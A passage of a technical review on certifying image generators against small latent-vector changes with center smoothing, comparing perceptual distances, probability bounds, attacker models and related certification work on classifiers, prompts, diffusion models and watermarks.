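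With E-LPIPS, the attack for missed differences produced images only 3 times as far from the original as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times. In the attack for false alarms, the average distance fell from 3.1 to 0.63 times the mean distance between different photographs. Agreement with people on BAPPS was 69.2%, about the same as for ordinary LPIPS. But Kettunen and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee, and E-LPIPS is not immune to attack. Ghildyal and Liu distorted images slightly to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tried the same images on other distances. The distorted images reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings, compared with 6% for the VGG version of LPIPS.

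E-LPIPS satisfies the relaxed triangle inequality with γ = 2. For any fixed transformation T, the distance is still a weighted sum of squared feature differences, so

d(T(a), T(c)) ≤ 2 (d(T(a), T(b)) + d(T(b), T(c))).

Averaging both sides over T gives

d_E(a, c) ≤ 2 (d_E(a, b) + d_E(b, c)).

The published bound of 10R̂ therefore applies to E-LPIPS. The bound of 9R̂ also applies, because E-LPIPS becomes a squared Euclidean distance if we scale the features for each transformation by the square root of its probability and join them into one long vector per image.

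The main disadvantage is the computing time. Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise value. A certificate for BigGAN needs about 14,000 pictures, so VGG would have to process about 4.2 million transformed copies. If VGG accounts for half of the usual three minutes per certificate, the new certificate would take roughly eight hours.

An average of 300 random evaluations is also only an estimate of d_E, and the proof doesn't allow for errors in the distance. We can avoid this by drawing 300 transformations once and using them for every picture and latent vector. The average over this fixed set is itself a distance with the same γ, so the certificate applies to it without additional error. Kettunen and colleagues found that a fixed set gives less protection against attacks than fresh random transformations, but this matters less for a generator, where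 the attacker can't set individual pixels.

### Sturdier feature networks

R-LPIPS takes no more computation than ordinary LPIPS. It keeps AlexNet unchanged and fits the channel weights on deliberately altered images. It also has γ = 2, as long as the weights are not negative. However, it is only modestly more robust. For distortions produced by neural networks, changes of up to 8/255 to one of the two versions lowered agreement with people from 83.5% to 68.4% for ordinary LPIPS and from 83.0% to 74.8% for R-LPIPS.

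LipSim's cosine distance also has γ = 2, so we can use it in the certificate whenever LipSim doesn't abstain. We can also use the distance that Croce and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning CLIP on altered images. This distance is the square root of the cosine distance, so the factor is three.

Croce and colleagues compared these distances under changes to the reference image of up to 4/255. The table gives the percentage agreement with people. The last row is a version of CLIP that they also fine-tuned on NIGHTS.

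| Distance | NIGHTS, unchanged | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, unchanged | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

The fine-tuned CLIP is the most promising replacement. It agrees with people almost as often as DreamSim does on NIGHTS, needs only one network, and is much more robust to attack. Croce and colleagues also repeated the experiment that started from a grey image, this time using a version of CLIP trained on altered images. The resulting image showed the content of the original photograph, which suggests that it is harder to produce large differences that this version misses.

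LipSim is the only distance in the table with a proof. Ghazanfari and colleagues prove that a small pixel change can't change the distance much, which limits false alarms, but they don't prove that a large visible change increases the distance. For example, a network that returned the same features for every image would satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but all distances would be zero.

To rule out missed differences, we need a distance that can't be small when the images differ greatly. One simple option is to combine LPIPS with the pixel distance P and certify

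D(a, b) = max(√LPIPS(a, b), c · P(a, b)),

where the user chooses the positive constant c. Both parts obey the ordinary triangle inequality, and so does the larger of the two. Center smoothing with D therefore guarantees that √LPIPS is at most 3R̂ and P is at most 3R̂/c.

Let P be the root-mean-square difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the certificate limits P to 0.01, at most one of the 16,384 pixels in a BigGAN picture can change completely from black to white, so the pictures look nearly the same regardless of LPIPS's weak directions. But if the object's position varies slightly across the noise cloud, P becomes large even though people hardly notice the change, and the bound on P is then too loose to exclude anything.

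## What does a certificate promise, and what does it leave out?

Kumar and Goldstein state the guarantee for a latent vector x in one line: with probability at least 0.99, for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε1,

d(f̂(x), f̂(x′)) ≤ ε2.

Even with a perceptual distance that matched human vision perfectly, this line would promise less than a quick reading suggests.

### Which model the certificate covers

f̂ is the smoothed model, so a company that certifies a generator and then deploys the plain version has no guarantee. No better proof could close this gap. Suppose somebody alters BigGAN so that it returns random dots for one particular latent vector x′ and leaves everything else unchanged. Gaussian noise practically never lands exactly on x′, so the sampled pictures, R̂ and ε2 all stay the same. The certificate is still correct, but the plain generator returns dots at x′.

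The smoothed model must also use the certificate's noise level for every input. If someone certifies with σ = 0.05 and then smooths with σ = 0.02 to get more faithful pictures, they are running a different model, which the certificate doesn't cover.

### A limit on change

ε2 limits how far the picture moves from the clean output, whatever that output is. A generator that returns the same grey square for every latent vector has a perfect certificate, ε2 = 0. If the clean picture is ugly, misleading or harmful, a small ε2 makes it likely that the neighbouring pictures are too.

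Attacks on classifiers exploit this. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes altered images that have a wrong label and a valid certificate, but the changes are large in Euclidean length. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, made such changes hard to see by restricting them to the image regions that matter most to the classifier. On ImageNet, the altered images often had certified radii at least as large as those of the originals. These certificates are still correct, because they guarantee only that the label is stable, and the attacker moves the image to a place where the classifier is wrong but stable.

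A service might receive a latent vector and certify it on arrival. If the sender's original vector is within ε1 of the received one, the two smoothed pictures are within ε2 of each other. If an attacker has moved the vector farther than ε1, the certificate is still valid but gives no information about the sender's picture. The service can't tell from ε2 which case applies.

### One latent vector at a time

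Every new latent vector needs its own certificate, which takes another 14,000 generator runs. The certificate also covers only comparisons between x and a changed vector. If x′ and x″ are both within ε1 of x, their pictures can differ from each other by up to 4ε2 in LPIPS.

There is a cheaper kind of guarantee for classifiers. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, distinguish a pointwise guarantee, which holds for each input, from a marginal one, which holds on average over inputs. They calibrate a quick test on a set of ordinary inputs so that it rarely approves an input whose label an attacker has flipped. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the quick test certified 56% of ImageNet images using one network run each. Ordinary smoothing certified 70% using 1,950 runs each. (Both methods need another 50 runs to find the label.)

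A simple marginal guarantee is also possible for a generator. Suppose we certify 50 random latent vectors, find that their largest ε2 is v, and then draw one more vector. Each of the 51 is equally likely to have the largest ε2, apart from ties, so the new vector's ε2 is at most v with probability at least 50/51, or 98%. The new vector's smoothed picture still takes 4,030 runs, but we can skip the other 10,000 that would be needed to compute its ε2.

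This works only if the attacker changes the vector after the random draw. An attacker who can choose the starting point will look for one where the generator's output changes fastest, and the medians that Kumar and Goldstein report over fifty random vectors don't describe such a point. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, found a large gap between chosen and ordinary inputs in classifiers. They picked training images likely to lie close to the border between two classes, gave them false labels, and trained the classifier on them. Against one standard defence, small changes restored the original label for 91% of the images whose false label the classifier had learned. An ordinary attack of the same strength succeeded on 37% of ordinary images. Some of this gap is to be expected, because it is probably easier to push an image back to its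 true label than away from it.

### The meaning of "for all x′"

The 0.99 probability allows for two kinds of failure, with α1 = α2 = 0.005. The second, α2, covers the chance that the measured radius R̂ is too small. We measure R̂ once, at x, and if it is large enough, it is large enough for every x′ at the same time.

The smoothed picture for x′, however, comes from a new computation with new noise. Kumar and Goldstein's proof relies on this computation succeeding, meaning that the ball around the returned picture must hold enough of the cloud around x′. The allowance for failure, α1, applies again to each x′ and each repeated run.

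"For all x′" therefore has to mean "for each x′". An attacker who makes 1,000 tries could expect up to about five failures. The probability of at least one failure could be as high as 50% after 139 tries and 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3% after 1,000. A failure means only that a step of the proof doesn't hold, and because the bound is loose, the picture may still be within ε2.

These numbers are upper limits, and we can lower them enormously without drawing any more samples. Take n = 2,000 and Δ = 0.08, the probable settings for BigGAN. The computation at x′ can go wrong in three ways:

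1. None of the 30 candidates falls into the smallest ball that holds at least 58% of the cloud. The probability is at most 0.42³⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹².
2. Less than half of the sample falls into that ball. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability is at most e^(−2nΔ²) = e^(−25.6) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹².
3. The chosen candidate's ball holds half of the sample but less than 42% of the cloud. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the probability is at most 8 × 10⁻¹² for each candidate, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for all 30 together.

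The total is about one in four billion, so even a million tries would give the attacker at most a 0.024% chance of success. The published α1 is much larger because it allows for sampling errors of Δ1 = 0.039, although the proof still holds with errors of 0.08.

The same is true of α2. At ε1 = σ, R̂ is too small only if 90.2% of the 10,000 measured pictures fall within a radius that holds at most 88.5% of the cloud. The binomial probability of this is below one in a million. Repeated attempts are therefore a gap in the guarantee as Kumar and Goldstein state it, but hardly a weakness of the procedure they ran.

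Hu and colleagues argue that, for smoothing in general, even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes far more samples. The second objection is weak for center smoothing, even with the published inequalities. The required number of samples grows only logarithmically as the failure probability shrinks, so going from 0.005 to one in a billion takes about four times as many. But the failure probability stays above zero however many samples are used, whereas a Lipschitz bound holds with certainty.

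The guarantee also requires the procedure to return a picture at x′ instead of abstaining, so an attacker might try to cause abstentions. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attacks during training that later let the attacker make a certified classifier abstain at will, forcing the system to rely on whatever fallback it has. With center smoothing, changing a latent vector doesn't cause abstentions, because the ball holds about half of the cloud around any x′. With the BigGAN settings, roughly one run in 200 abstains, and the user can repeat it.

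### Fixing the noise

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains from repeated attempts. If a randomized classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. They recommend fixing the random seed so that the same input always gets the same answer. On small photographs, this deterministic version withstood repeated attempts better than the random one, however many noisy copies each prediction used. Against an optimised attack, the two were about equally robust once that number reached about five. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining many results and doesn't require unpredictability.

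For a generator, a fixed seed makes the smoothed picture reproducible, but it weakens the guarantee if the attacker knows the seed. α1 limits the probability of failure only for an x′ chosen without knowledge of the noise. An attacker who knows the noise can run the smoothing privately for many vectors and submit only one that fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues state the necessary assumption: the attacker may know everything about the model, but the noise is new for each query and unknown when the attacker chooses the change. Failures are so rare with fresh noise that fixing the seed could create a larger problem than the one it solves.

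The certificate also depends on the noise having the distribution the proof assumes. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) studies attacks on the random number generator used for smoothing. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, and *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) proposes a fix for this mismatch.

Rounding and faulty noise are among the few things that could make a correct theorem fail in practice. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample inside the certified radius contradicts a certificate. With smoothing, however, one wrong answer may just be bad luck in the sampling, as the floating-point paper notes. A tester who finds a picture farther than ε2 from the clean one should therefore repeat both computations. Given the probabilities above, a second violation would almost certainly mean a bug or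 bad noise.

### Who could change a latent vector slightly?

The certificate covers an attacker who can alter a latent vector slightly but can't replace it. Such an attacker is hard to imagine, except perhaps where a system rejects vectors that differ too much from a stored copy. Someone who can enter a latent vector directly can enter any vector, and has no reason to stay within 0.05 of a given one. Users of an ordinary image service can't alter the vector if the service draws it for them.

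Accidental changes are more plausible. Storing a typical BigGAN latent vector with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones moves it by at most 0.006, well inside the certified range. Rounding every entry to two decimals can move it by up to 0.057, just outside the range. A guarantee about typical errors would often be enough for accidents, but the certificate requires no assumption about how the errors arise.

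Other attackers change something other than the latent vector:

- *The picture given to an encoder.* A certificate for the decoder covers this attack only if the encoder moves the latent vector by at most ε1. With an encoder whose Lipschitz constant is 5 and ε1 = 0.05, this holds for picture changes up to a length of 0.01. The alternative is to add the noise to the picture and smooth the encoder and decoder together, as Kumar and Goldstein did with small autoencoders.
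- *The text prompt.* *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) reports that minor changes to a prompt can badly distort the image. Text has no natural small Euclidean change, since a single letter turns "a red ball" into "a red bell".
- *The generator's weights.* The Gaussian bound applies to any list of numbers, so one could add the noise to the weights and keep the latent vector fixed. Center smoothing would then bound the effect of small weight changes on the picture.

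For prompts, *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) offers a statistical guarantee instead. The method introduces random typos into about 10% of the words and discards altered prompts whose meaning, as measured by CLIP, has changed too much. It then generates images from the original and the altered prompt, and tests whether the second set matches the original prompt significantly less well. The result is a lower bound, with a stated confidence, on the share of random typos that leave the output unaffected. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who picks the worst typo. The test is also a weak check that the output is unaffected, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove there is none.

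### Other shapes of noise

Center smoothing can use other kinds of noise besides Gaussian. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* lists several alternatives. Noise that inserts and deletes connections in a graph gives certificates for edits to the graph, and random scaling gives certificates for changes of scale.

In the test on molecules, the average certified change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error. The model's error provides a natural scale for judging the certified radius, which LPIPS lacks. But the certificates only cover atomic movements of up to 2 femtometres, and a typical chemical bond is about 100,000 femtometres long.

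Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) adapt the noise to the data in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. For each input, they find the 500 most similar training examples and add more noise in directions where these examples differ more. The certified region is then an ellipsoid instead of a ball. At σ = 0.5, the certified accuracy of a smile detector on celebrity photographs rose from 50% to 93%.

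That comparison is generous, because the same σ doesn't give regions of the same size. The ellipsoid is narrow wherever the neighbours hardly differ and has no thickness outside the directions they span, so an attacker can leave it with a tiny change. Niazi and colleagues say they are aiming at natural variation, not attacks. The guarantee also covers only a model whose noise for the changed input keeps the shape computed at the original input. A deployed system sees only the changed input, so it would compute a new shape from that input's neighbours.

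A generator could avoid this problem by using one fixed noise shape for all latent vectors, with less noise in the few directions that change the picture most. The same proof would work after rescaling the latent space. The pictures in the cloud would be more alike, but the certified region would be narrowest in the directions an attacker would choose.

### Does certification make a model secure?

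*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certification methods need to overcome significant problems before real systems can use them meaningfully. The three gaps it identifies all apply here.

It calls one of them "detection without distinction". A certificate concerns what could happen near an input and doesn't show whether the input itself is clean. The service that certifies latent vectors on arrival has this problem.

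Practitioners also lack clear criteria for judging a certification scheme. An engineer who reads that BigGAN has some ε2 at ε1 = 0.05 can't tell whether the input radius covers a realistic attack, or whether the output radius excludes a visible change. For the face detector, at least the output radius has an obvious meaning.

Finally, the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much, which could itself be a security risk. Users told that a generator has a certificate may well assume that the certificate covers the plain generator, all latent vectors and image quality.

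I find no flaw in these points as warnings about use, but they don't count against the theorem.

Vo and colleagues similarly advise caution in treating a large certified radius as a sign of a correct label, but stress that the certificates themselves remain valid. Certificates are also still worth working on. Jung and Szyller observe that a single adversarial example can't refute a claim such as "90% robust accuracy", because the claim already allows for failures. A certificate is specific enough to be proved wrong, and a user who knows what it covers can combine it with other checks, such as verifying that a latent vector arrived unaltered.

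### Diffusion generators

BigGAN needs one network run per picture, while a diffusion model needs one for each denoising step. A certificate with the BigGAN settings requires generating 14,030 pictures, which means 56,120 network runs for a model with four steps and 701,500 for one with 50. At one second per picture, the certificate would take almost four hours. Even without a certificate, each smoothed picture would take 67 minutes, which is too slow for ordinary use.

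More computing power would speed up certification, but it would not solve the problem caused by the size of the latent vector. In *JIVE*, a chosen step of length 12 gave clearly different pictures in a model whose starting noise has 65,536 entries. With 10,000 samples and Δ = 0.08, ε1 must be below 2σ, so certifying a step of 12 requires a σ above 6. The original latent vector would then account for less than 3% of the variance of its noisy copies. Even if we scaled the copies back to the usual length, they would be almost unrelated random draws, and the certificate would be uninformative because the cloud would contain nearly everything the model can produce for the prompt.

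With σ = 0.05, as for BigGAN, the pictures in the cloud might be similar enough for a useful bound. But the certificate would cover changes of length at most about 0.1, about 1/120 the length of the step in *JIVE*. Gaussian center smoothing could therefore protect a model of this kind against rounding errors, but would do little against the changes known to matter.

No published certificate seems to bound the perceptual change in a diffusion generator's pictures. Seferis and colleagues noted in 2025 that most defences for generative models were empirical and that work on certifying them was at an early stage. Existing certificates that involve diffusion models or generated images guarantee other properties. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to clean up noisy photographs before they are classified, and certifies the classifier's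 label. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) certifies that limited changes to a finished picture can neither remove a watermark nor forge one.

*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) certifies an ownership mark in the text-to-image model itself. The attacker steals a copy of the model and changes its weights to destroy the mark. In a test of an existing uncertified mark, random weight changes had to reach a size of 0.009 to noticeably weaken detection, while deliberately chosen changes needed only 0.0003. As with latent vectors, random tests greatly underestimate the effect of deliberate changes.

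Cert-LAS trains the mark to survive Gaussian noise on the weights, with a different noise level for each layer. To check a suspect model, the owner adds such noise to it and measures how often a private classifier assigns the model's pictures to a secret target class. If this happens significantly more often than with an unmarked model, the owner can claim the suspect as a copy. Qi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the difference between the two models that holds for all weight changes within a certified range. The bound protects the evidence of ownership but does not limit how much the pictures can change.
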